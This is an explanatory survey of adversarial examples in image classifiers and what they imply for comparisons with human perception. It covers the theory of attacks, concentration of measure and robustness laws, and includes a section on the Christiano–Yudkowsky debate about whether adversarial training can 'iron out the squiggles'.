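# Do learned vision models generalise like human perception?

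## The claim and its terms

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and names what it shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Since about 2012, the most accurate classifiers have been neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers supply labelled photographs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's answers are right, so nobody has to write rules for telling a dog from a bus. The trained network can then name objects in photographs that were not in its training data, which researchers call generalisation. People generalise too. A child who knows a few dogs can recognise a new one. Researchers in machine learning and vision science have not settled whether the two abilities are alike.

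In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made barely visible changes to photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, had classified correctly. A person still sees the same dog in an altered photograph of a dog, but AlexNet classifies it as an ostrich. It also labels every other altered picture in the same figure "ostrich", although the team chose the photographs at random.

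The team called such pictures adversarial examples. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) defined them as inputs made by applying "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" to ordinary data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it while people still see the original class. Because the definition depends on what people see, no program can verify an adversarial example, as Zack M. Davis points out in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on what these pictures imply for AI. A program can search for inputs on which a model's error is large, but only a person can say whether the result still looks normal.

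### Images, boundaries and attacks

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three brightness values per pixel, 150,528 in all, each between 0 and 1. This list is a vector, so every possible picture of that size is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest scores tie, and where a small change to the picture can change the class returned.

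Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. For a batch of labelled photographs, the computer works out how the loss would change if each adjustable number in the network, or parameter, rose slightly. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. The computer then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure, repeated many thousands of times, is called gradient descent. Afterwards engineers measure test accuracy, the share of images held back from training that the network classifies correctly.

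The held-back images usually come from the same source as the training images, so high test accuracy is weak evidence of how well a model handles out-of-distribution inputs, such as sketches or heavily blurred photographs, which come from a different source. It is also weak evidence of how well the model handles adversarial examples, because random sampling almost never lands on them, even though they lie very close to ordinary photographs. Szegedy and colleagues describe them as low-probability "pockets" that are easy to find with a directed search but not with random noise.

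The directed search uses the same calculus as training. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Davis observes that the property that makes a network trainable also makes it easy to attack. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini says that there is basically one way to generate adversarial examples, gradient descent, and that this makes it fairly clear how to evaluate any proposed defence.

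An attack needs a limit, since an attacker without one could simply replace the dog with an ostrich. The limit is the perturbation budget, ε, the largest change an attack may make, as measured by a norm. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker shifts each of the 150,528 values by 0.03, a change too small to see, the maximum norm is 0.03 but the Euclidean norm is about 11.6. That is about 9% of the typical Euclidean distance between two photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers, which Davis gives as about 130.

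Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within a stated budget. A better attack can only lower the figure, so it is an upper estimate of the true value.

The best-known defence puts the attack inside the training. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss L small on images x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the worst altered version of each image:

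$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+r,\, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximum, an attacker finds the alteration r, within the budget, that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, a defender chooses the parameters that keep the average loss lowest under those alterations. In practice, the computer approximates the inner step with projected gradient descent, which takes several steps up the loss and, after each one, moves the image back to the nearest point inside the budget. The computer then updates the parameters using the altered image and its original label. The formula therefore relies on the assumption that every picture within distance ε of a photo of a dog is also a picture of a dog.

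### Three meanings of "smooth"

Writers on this subject often say that networks are not smooth, or not continuous, and they mean at least three different properties by it.

A classifier has **local stability** at an image if it gives the same answer for all images within a small distance ε of that image. An adversarial example within ε proves that the classifier lacks local stability there.

If a function has **Lipschitz constant** L, its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. A small Lipschitz constant therefore limits how fast the scores can change anywhere in the input space.

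**Perceptual continuity** brings in people. A classifier has it when images that look alike to people receive alike outputs.

A toy case shows that the Lipschitz constant alone does not determine local stability. An image has a single pixel of brightness x, and a program answers "light" when the score 0.01 × (x − 0.5) is positive and "dark" otherwise. The Lipschitz constant L is only 0.01, but an image with brightness 0.501 changes class when its brightness falls by 0.002, so the program is not locally stable there for a budget of 0.002. Multiplying the score by 100,000 raises L to 1,000 and leaves every image in the same class. With either score, an image with brightness 0.9 stays "light" under any change smaller than 0.4. For a two-class program like this one, stability is guaranteed by the ratio of the score to the constant, since the answer cannot change if the image changes by less than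 |score| / L.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet. The product of these bounds is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. They correctly warned that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, and added that a small bound would guarantee that there are none. However, this guarantee holds only if the bound is small relative to the gap between the top score and the other scores.

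A classifier can have local stability without perceptual continuity, or the reverse, because pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two pictures look. Suppose a grid of 28 by 28 pixels is filled with alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide. Shifting the pattern sideways by one column flips every pixel, so the Euclidean distance between the two pictures is 28, the largest the grid allows, but a person sees the same fine stripes. A classifier could be stable within a distance of 3 around each picture and still label the two differently. Now suppose a 7 is drawn on the same grid and its top bar, say ten pixels, is erased. The distance is only about 3.2, but a person now reads a 1. A classifier that agrees with people must change its answer, so it is not locally stable within a distance of 4. Local stability is therefore a reasonable requirement only within distances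 smaller than the smallest change that alters what people see.

This report takes its name for the third sense from the statistician Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, in which the section on adversarial examples is headed "The Learned Classifier Isn't Perceptually Continuous". Shalizi found the Lipschitz analysis unpersuasive as an explanation, since the constant is a global property and the failure is local. He offered a simpler account, which he marked as speculation. On this account, a network is trained to do well on a finite set of points. Around each point is a large gap with no other examples, and the training objective does not refer to what happens inside it. The network, in his words, "is doing exactly what it's designed to do", because small-scale continuity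 was never part of the task.

Shalizi describes ten million training images as far fewer than the dimensions of the input space, but a colour photograph of the usual size has about 150,000 dimensions, so the images outnumber the dimensions. The conclusion still holds, because the number of examples needed to leave no gaps grows exponentially with the dimension, and ten million is far too few. The account does not explain why gradient descent fills the gaps as it does. Many functions that fit the same ten million points would also be constant in a small ball around each point, and an objective that ignores these balls does not explain why training arrives at a function that varies inside them.

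Shalizi also compared the 2013 result with the opposite result from Nguyen and colleagues, who searched for the largest changes that leave a network's answer the same. They produced pictures that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that networks assign to a familiar class with more than 99% confidence. Local stability doesn't apply to these pictures, because no ordinary photograph lies near them, but perceptual continuity does. Shalizi concluded from the two findings that the regions people and networks assign to a class have quite different shapes.

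### The argument in premises

The case for a deep difference between networks and human perception usually runs as follows.

1. People expect local stability. A change too small to notice does not turn a dog into an ostrich, so a competent classifier should give one answer throughout a small neighbourhood of each photograph.
2. Neural networks with ordinary training lack local stability. For almost any photograph that they classify correctly, a search finds an altered copy within an imperceptible budget that they classify wrongly.
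3. People rely on stable features, that is, on properties of an image that still indicate its class after changes people regard as irrelevant. The outline of a dog is an example.
4. Therefore people and networks generalise differently away from ordinary images.

The first two steps come almost directly from Szegedy and colleagues. They noted that earlier arguments for deep networks assumed good behaviour close to the training examples, and reported that "the smoothness assumption that underlies many kernel methods does not hold". (Kernel methods are an older family of classifiers that label a new input by its similarity to training examples.) This assumption, local stability, is that an image within a small radius of a training image will get a high probability of the correct class. Their evidence for the second step is strong for the networks they attacked, because one altered picture is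 enough to show that the assumption fails for a given photograph, and they found one for every image they tried.

The third step is a claim about people, so it needs evidence from people, which has to be very different from evidence about networks. An attacker who has a copy of a network can compute in which direction to change 150,528 values at once. Nobody can compute this for a human visual system, so a person may never have been fooled by a tiny alteration because nobody has a good enough attack. In 2014, Shalizi asked what adversarial examples for humans would look like and suggested an online experiment to find out.

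The three premises do not logically entail the conclusion. A network could classify sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs just as people do and still have small regions of error close to each of those images. A network could also be locally stable everywhere within a small perturbation limit and still classify every sketch of a dog as fabric. The argument therefore needs a link between these regions of error and the network's broader behaviour, which is usually a claim about features. On this view, a network is unstable because it uses non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class in ordinary data but that a perturbation within the limit can reverse. A classifier that relies on faint pixel patterns where people rely on outlines will disagree with people whenever the two cues diverge, whether in a sketch or in an adversarial attack. If the regions of error are instead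 a by-product of geometry in very high dimensions, a network might have them and still share most of its features with people.

Step 4 is therefore a hypothesis that steps 1 to 3 make plausible, and it can hold to different degrees. "Differently" may mean that a network makes errors on different images than people do, or that it makes errors more often on the same images. Only the first would be evidence against shared features.

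### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment researchers are interested in photographs that vision models misread because they worry, more generally, that a learned function that is right on nearly all natural inputs may be wrong on the inputs that heavy optimisation finds.

Suppose a network scores plans by how good people would judge them to be, and it badly overrates one plan in a billion. Someone who checks a thousand ordinary plans has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding such an error. A program that searches a trillion plans for the highest score will encounter about a thousand of these errors, and because the overrated plans have inflated scores, it may well return one. The search finds the scoring network's errors much as an attacker finds an image classifier's, but without hostile intent. Davis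 therefore treats the robustness of machine learning as a possible crux for views about the long-term future.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already disagreed about it in 2018. Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018) summarised Christiano's plans for building AI assistants that remain under human control, and Yudkowsky answered in a long comment, part of which Davis quotes. He expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in the function it learns, meaning inputs that look typical of the training data but on which the intended labelling fails. "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power," he wrote, at least not in amounts that the universe could supply. He did not expect Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on adversarial examples, to have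 a competitive method without squiggles by the time anyone tried to build a general AI by machine learning, though he would have recommended giving Goodfellow a billion dollars to try if Goodfellow could use it.

Christiano replied that he did not really know what "squiggles" meant. He said that a model that does badly because its inputs have changed can be retrained on the new inputs, and he thought the harder case was one where even very few failures would be catastrophic. On adversarial examples, he guessed that the smallest network that classifies *all* slightly altered photographs correctly is larger than the smallest one that gets most of them right, and needs more data. With a large enough network and enough data, he thought adversarial training would probably work. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

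Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed more about the state of the art than their tone suggests. Zhu's FAQ, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, lists worst-case guarantees among the major open problems of his agenda and calls robustness to adversarial inputs a broad open question in machine learning. They disagreed about whether known methods plus more resources would solve the problem. This is partly testable. As networks and datasets grow, robust accuracy should approach ordinary test accuracy if Christiano is right, and level off well below it if Yudkowsky is. The test is lopsided, though, because a good score against today's attacks within a small budget would not rule out the squiggles that Yudkowsky said a powerful intelligence could find.

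Six years later Davis leaned cautiously towards Christiano's side. He preferred to explain adversarial examples by a mixture of non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry, and thought that better and perhaps more expensive training could fix both. He doubted that networks were simply overfitting to accidental quirks of their training data, because a picture made to fool one network often fools others, and different networks would rarely pick up the same quirks. He was most impressed by a finding from Gaziv and colleagues that attacks on adversarially trained networks also changed people's answers. "To my inexpert eyes", he wrote, this was a clue that ironing out the squiggles might be feasible. He added that it was perhaps too early to call the dispute, and that adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable to some other kinds of attack.

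Readers of the essay raised several objections. One noted that KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go mainly by playing against itself, is also vulnerable to adversarial play. If the trouble came only from misleading patterns in a dataset, a system that generates its own data should have escaped it. This is evidence against datasets being the sole cause, but Davis had not claimed that they were. Another reader doubted that real categories have smooth boundaries. Whether a business plan will succeed, for example, may depend on minute details, just as some mathematical procedures give different results from neighbouring starting points at every scale. The reply in the thread was that an intricate boundary can still be learnable, and that the worry is about a gap between the true boundary and the learned one. The reply seems right for photographs, since people's judgements of dogs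 and ostriches do not flip under invisible changes, as far as anyone has noticed.

The most searching criticism was of adversarial training, the method Davis hoped would work. The commenter argued that it seems to treat only symptoms, because it makes a model rely less on certain features without giving it the right ones. It also requires the engineer to specify in advance how far an attacker may change an input, and to assume that everything within that distance of a labelled example has the same label. This assumption is safe for small changes to photographs, but nobody has a measure of distance that would make it safe for plans or descriptions of possible futures. The alternative is to ask people to label each new case, which is slow and expensive, and the model would learn their mistakes on any adversarial examples that fool people.

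## Theory of unstable classifiers

### Small changes that add up

Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* made the opposite case, that networks are unstable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each of its d input values by a fixed weight, adds up the products and answers according to the sign of the total:

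$$\text{score}(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The best attack raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. All the terms then push the total the same way, and the score rises by

$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_d|).$$

A standard input photograph has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and each value can change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, the aligned change shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the attacker chooses the signs at random, the rises and falls mostly cancel, and the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. The aligned change shifts the score about 388 times as much, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of inputs. The gap therefore widens as pictures get larger,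 so a classifier can pass every test with random noise and still fail under attack.

A shift of 5.9 changes the answer only if the original score was smaller than that. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the ε an attacker needs depends on how far the picture lies from the decision boundary. The linear account must therefore also assume that the weights do not match the picture too closely. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, and pixel values are around 0.5, the score is typically about 0.01 × 0.5 × 388, or 1.9, and the attack easily reverses it. If every positive weight fell on a white pixel and every negative weight on a black one, the score would be about 750, and no invisible change could reverse it.

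The experiments in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* suggest that trained classifiers are closer to the first case. The attack moved every pixel by ε in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of the altered digits wrong at ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits readable. A deep network that classified all ten digits got 89.4% wrong. A single step would rarely work if the network's score rose and fell repeatedly within the budget, so this is fair evidence that the score is nearly linear over that range.

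The linear account complicates the claim that networks are "not smooth". The score above changes at the same gradual rate everywhere. Its Lipschitz constant is 3.9 for Euclidean distance and 1,505 for the maximum norm. The aligned change has a Euclidean length of 1.5, which multiplied by 3.9 gives the shift of about 5.9. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, call smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term" for this kind of reason, since its meaning depends on the choice of distance and the region of input space being considered.

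Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different outputs, because with enough units it can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The theorem that guarantees this does not show that training will find such a function. There are three separate questions: whether an accurate and stable classifier exists, whether a limited set of examples is enough to learn one, and whether gradient descent finds it.

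### Networks with random weights

Most image classifiers are built from layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and replaces the negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved in 2021 that such networks are unstable before any training. They drew all the weights at random and fixed an input x. With probability at least 1 − δ, a step r along the gradient then reverses the sign of the output, and its length satisfies

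$$\frac{\|r\|}{\|x\|} \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{d}}.$$

For a photograph, 1/√d is about 0.26%. But the constant C grows with the number of layers, so the formula gives no definite percentage for a real network.

The proof by Bartlett and colleagues supplies the premise that the linear account lacked, which is that the network is almost linear near the input. When the weights are random, the output is small compared with the length of the gradient times the length of the input, and the gradient barely changes within a fairly large ball around the input. A small step along the gradient is therefore enough to change the output's sign. The result holds for a fixed number of layers whose widths do not differ too much. If the depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs, the output becomes almost constant, which removes the adversarial examples but also makes the network useless. *Existence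 of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture.

The theorem matters even though nobody classifies photographs with an untrained network, because gradient descent usually starts from random weights. A network therefore begins training unstable, and something in training has to remove the instability. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

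### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied networks trained on an artificial task simple enough to analyse fully. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space that lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one. Answering "inner" when the point's distance from the centre is below 1.15 is a perfect and stable rule.

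The team trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, moving each point back onto its sphere after every step so that the correct answer never changed. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

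Gilmer and colleagues proved that something like this must happen to any classifier that makes errors on the sphere. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off a share p of a bell curve. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10.

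In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the height of a random point above the equator has a standard deviation of only 0.045. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface, its errors are farthest from the rest of the sphere when they form a cap around one pole. But that cap reaches down to a height of 0.10, and most of the sphere's surface is just below it.

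The team compared this limit with three kinds of network, trained on anywhere from 1,000 points to an unlimited number. Wherever they could measure an error rate, the errors were about as far away as the limit allows. The network with no visible errors did slightly worse. Its errors were at a distance of 0.18, while an error rate of one in ten million would still permit an average distance of 0.23.

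### Do photographs fill their space like a sphere?

Mathematicians call the sphere's property concentration of measure. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines a concentrated space as one in which any region with a fixed share of the probability, such as 1%, lies close to almost all the points. If photographs came from such a space, then for any classifier with 1% error, almost every photograph would be close to an image it misclassifies.

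*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves results of this kind for spheres and for the cube of images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The cube theorem assumes that the images are not too concentrated in a small part of the cube, and its guarantees are much weaker than the sphere theorem's for attacks measured in the maximum norm. Fawzi and colleagues instead assume that a smooth function turns Gaussian noise into images. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) argues that their proof needs images of different classes to come from nearby noise values, a condition that fails if the images lie on a thin, jagged surface.

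Photographs probably do not fill the cube evenly, since pixels set at random give static. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that whether a stable and accurate classifier exists depends on whether the data are packed into regions of small volume. They also call this packing "concentration", but it can make stability possible, whereas concentration of measure rules it out. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives a more exact condition. Adversarial examples are avoidable only if the volume each class occupies shrinks exponentially with the number of pixels, at a rate that depends on the budget.

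Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a way to estimate concentration from samples and applied it to standard image collections. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the limit concentration sets on robust accuracy is far above what the best adversarially trained networks reach, so concentration can explain only a small part of their vulnerability. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) notes that the original method relied on a heuristic search and that its estimates were hard to trust, but introduces a more accurate method that strengthened the conclusion.

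Gilmer and colleagues found much the same on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Digits vary a lot along a few directions and little along the rest, so errors placed far out along one of those few directions are far from most digits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry and concludes that it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

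### Errors in random noise

Random noise does spread evenly in every direction, even if photographs do not. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, therefore applied the geometry to noisy copies of a single picture. They added to each pixel value a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the classifier's decision boundary is flat, the share μ of noisy copies that it gets wrong determines how far the original picture is from the boundary:

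$$\text{distance} = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23 from the original picture. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values per picture, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. The classifier would therefore have an adversarial example about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy picture is.

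Networks need not have flat boundaries, so the team checked whether they do. For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they measured the noise level that produces 1% errors and the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. Most images lay near the line that the formula predicts. The largest departure came from an adversarially trained network, whose boundary was farther away than predicted. On this evidence, a flat boundary close to the image is enough to produce small adversarial examples, without the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues described or the "squiggles" that Yudkowsky expected. The match is not perfect, however. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a particular kind of error at a distance of 0.246 and the attack found it at 0.189, but an attack free to aim for any wrong class succeeded at 0.024.

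Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that holds for decision boundaries of any shape. If a classifier has error rate μ on pictures with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.1, raising that median from 0.23 to 0.5 would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about three in ten million.

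In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They found a successful attack on each vulnerable image, then tried 2,000 random changes up to ten times as long as the attack. Most images kept their class, as the flat-boundary formula predicts. Under this formula, a random change ten times as long as the distance to the boundary crosses it with probability Φ(−5.5), less than one in 50 million, so 2,000 trials would almost always miss. The error rate under much heavier noise is still informative about how close the adversarial examples are.

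Kindermans and Staats (*When adversarial examples are excusable*, 2022) tested whether adversarial errors are just ordinary errors that happen to lie nearby. They used a controlled visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes and could approximate training on unlimited data. The networks' ordinary errors were mostly close to that boundary, on pictures that also looked harder to a person. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the attack was restricted to pictures the task could generate, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest were mostly near the true boundary. On the spheres, by contrast, the attack found errors without leaving the data. Most adversarial errors in the visual task fit Shalizi's account better, because they lie in gaps that the training objective does not cover.

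### Smooth fitting and the number of parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, argued that many networks are unstable because they are too small. Their theorem concerns a model with p parameters and n training examples of d values each. The labels contain some noise, with variance σ², that nobody could predict from the inputs. If the model's average squared error on the training set is lower than σ² by an amount g, which means that it has memorised some of the noise, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant L satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

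$$L \gtrsim \frac{g}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A model can memorise n labels with about n parameters, but L is then at least of order √d. Reducing L to order 1 requires about nd parameters.

The proof is essentially a counting argument. On concentrated data, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value at most inputs, so it fits random labels poorly. The chance that one fixed function matches n of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p functions, so unless p is at least about nd/L², the family probably contains no function that fits. Bubeck and Sellke also describe a smooth function that fits with about nd parameters, by placing a gentle bump at each training point, so the law can't be much improved.

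They applied the law to ImageNet in a passage they call "highly speculative". They guessed an effective dimension well below the pixel count, since photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and estimated that a robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robustly trained networks of the time had between 100 million and a billion. The estimate fits Christiano's guess that a network needs to be larger to classify all slightly altered photographs correctly than to classify most of them correctly.

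*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version of the theorem without assuming that the data are concentrated. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs, which include most classifiers, and training examples that depend on one another. It also restates the original theorem with explicit constants. For 14 million images of 200,000 values each and a network with 100 million parameters, with every other quantity set as favourably as the theorem permits, the lower bound on L is about 0.3. This doesn't rule out a robust network of that size, because the theorem counts any L of order 1 as robust. The theorem describes how the required size grows with the data, but it can't be used to show that a particular network is too small.

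L is also only loosely connected to adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues share Shalizi's doubt about global constants. They argue that a large one does not explain why adversarial examples are so common and easy to compute, because that depends on how the function behaves near each input. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that switches abruptly at the plane halfway between two training points. It is stable around both points but has no finite Lipschitz constant. The assumption of noisy labels also matters. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that without noise a small, smooth model might fit the data perfectly, and people rarely disagree about whether a clear photograph shows a dog.

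### Does an accurate and stable classifier exist?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four standard image datasets. For every image, they found the nearest training image of a different class, using the maximum norm. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, balls of radius ε around images from different classes do not overlap, so a classifier can label every point in the balls correctly.

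| Collection | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual budget ε | 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images from the last two collections. The separation exceeds 2ε in every row.

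Yang and colleagues then defined a classifier that uses the gap. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and returns the class with the smallest distance. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a dog photograph is at distance 0 from the dogs and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the dogs and more than r from every other class, so the answer stays the same. When the distances are divided by r, the resulting scores also change gradually, with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r around the data.

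Yang and colleagues note that the theorem requires separation between all the images that could ever occur, while the measurements cover only the images in the collections. A model that Sutton and colleagues use to explain their results shows how much this difference can matter. Take two classes, each a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, with their centres 0.1 apart. A plane halfway between the centres sorts random points with fewer than two errors in a million, because a typical point is only about 0.01 from its own centre, measured along the line joining the two centres. Two random points from different balls are about 1.4 apart, so a sample of points would look well separated. But moving a typical point of one ball by 0.1 turns it into a typical point of the other, so no accurate classifier can be stable to changes of that size.

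Human vision is better evidence that a stable classifier exists for photographs. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, and Pal and colleagues both argue that such a classifier exists because people name objects accurately and small changes to an image do not seem to affect their answers. This argument depends on human perception being stable, and the evidence for that is limited because nobody can run gradient-based attacks on people.

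### Learning a stable classifier from limited data

Prach and Lampert constructed a task for which a stable classifier exists, but a learner may not have enough examples to identify it. Each input has d values. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1, chosen at random, and some fixed rule assigns a label to each combination of these values. The last value is a tiny number whose sign is the label. A classifier that reads only the last value is always right, but an attacker can erase that value with a tiny change. Applying the rule to the large values instead gives a classifier that is equally accurate and stable.

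The rule can be any function, so a learner can only memorise it one combination at a time. With a million training examples, the construction needs just 27 values per input. The 26 large values have about 67 million combinations, and a million examples cover at most 1.5% of them. A stable learner can only guess on the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, no learning method gets more than 51% robust accuracy, although a trivial classifier reaches 100% ordinary accuracy.

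The rule that separates dog photographs from cat photographs is surely not arbitrary, and people learn it from far fewer examples than this construction would require. The theorem still shows that a stable classifier may not be learnable, even when one exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn. The tiny last value is also a simple model of a non-robust feature.

The gap is smaller for less contrived tasks. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* cites a result for data in bell-shaped clusters, where a classifier that withstands attacks measured by the maximum norm can need on the order of √d times as many examples as a merely accurate one. For an ordinary photograph, √d is 388. Computation may be another obstacle. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* mentions work by Bubeck and colleagues on tasks where robust training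 takes much more computation.

### What gradient descent finds

The spheres also show that gradient descent can miss a stable classifier, and even move away from one. Gilmer and colleagues designed a second network for the task whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. After a suitable rotation of the input, it answers "outer" when

$$\alpha_1 z_1^2 + \alpha_2 z_2^2 + \dots + \alpha_{500} z_{500}^2 > 1.$$

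The network classifies every point correctly exactly when all 500 coefficients are between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, gradient descent put every coefficient in that range. Training on a million examples left more than 300 of them outside it, but the network still made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards a direction whose coefficient is outside the range.

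The team then started the network from a perfect setting and kept training. The average loss continued to fall, but after 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. Ordinary training rewards greater confidence on typical points and has no special penalty for errors so rare that the training set contains none. Gradient descent therefore moved the network away from a flawless boundary while slightly lowering the average loss.

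*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that can solve the same task, which links any two points closer together than a little over √2. Random points on the inner sphere are almost exactly √2 apart, so they form one large connected group, while points on the outer sphere are farther apart and stay isolated. A small change to a new point does not change the links, and the resulting classifier is stable and nearly perfect. The paper also notes that it is extremely hard to train standard networks to be robust on the spheres when the dimension is large.

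*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that two-layer networks can fail in this way. Its proof uses a single direction, the sum of the training inputs after each is multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. Moving an input along this direction raises the signal to every hidden unit that pushes the output towards +1 and lowers the signal to every unit that pushes it towards −1, so many small effects add up, as they do in the linear account. This step relies on training inputs that are nearly orthogonal and few compared with their dimension. The theorem does not apply directly to image classifiers, because ordinary photographs have too much in common and training sets contain too many of them.

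## Tests on networks alone

Experimenters with a copy of a trained classifier can run it on as many pictures as they like and measure its instability directly, instead of deriving it from assumptions about weights or data. They need people only to say what the pictures show, and in most of the experiments below they judged that themselves by eye.

### The 2013 attack

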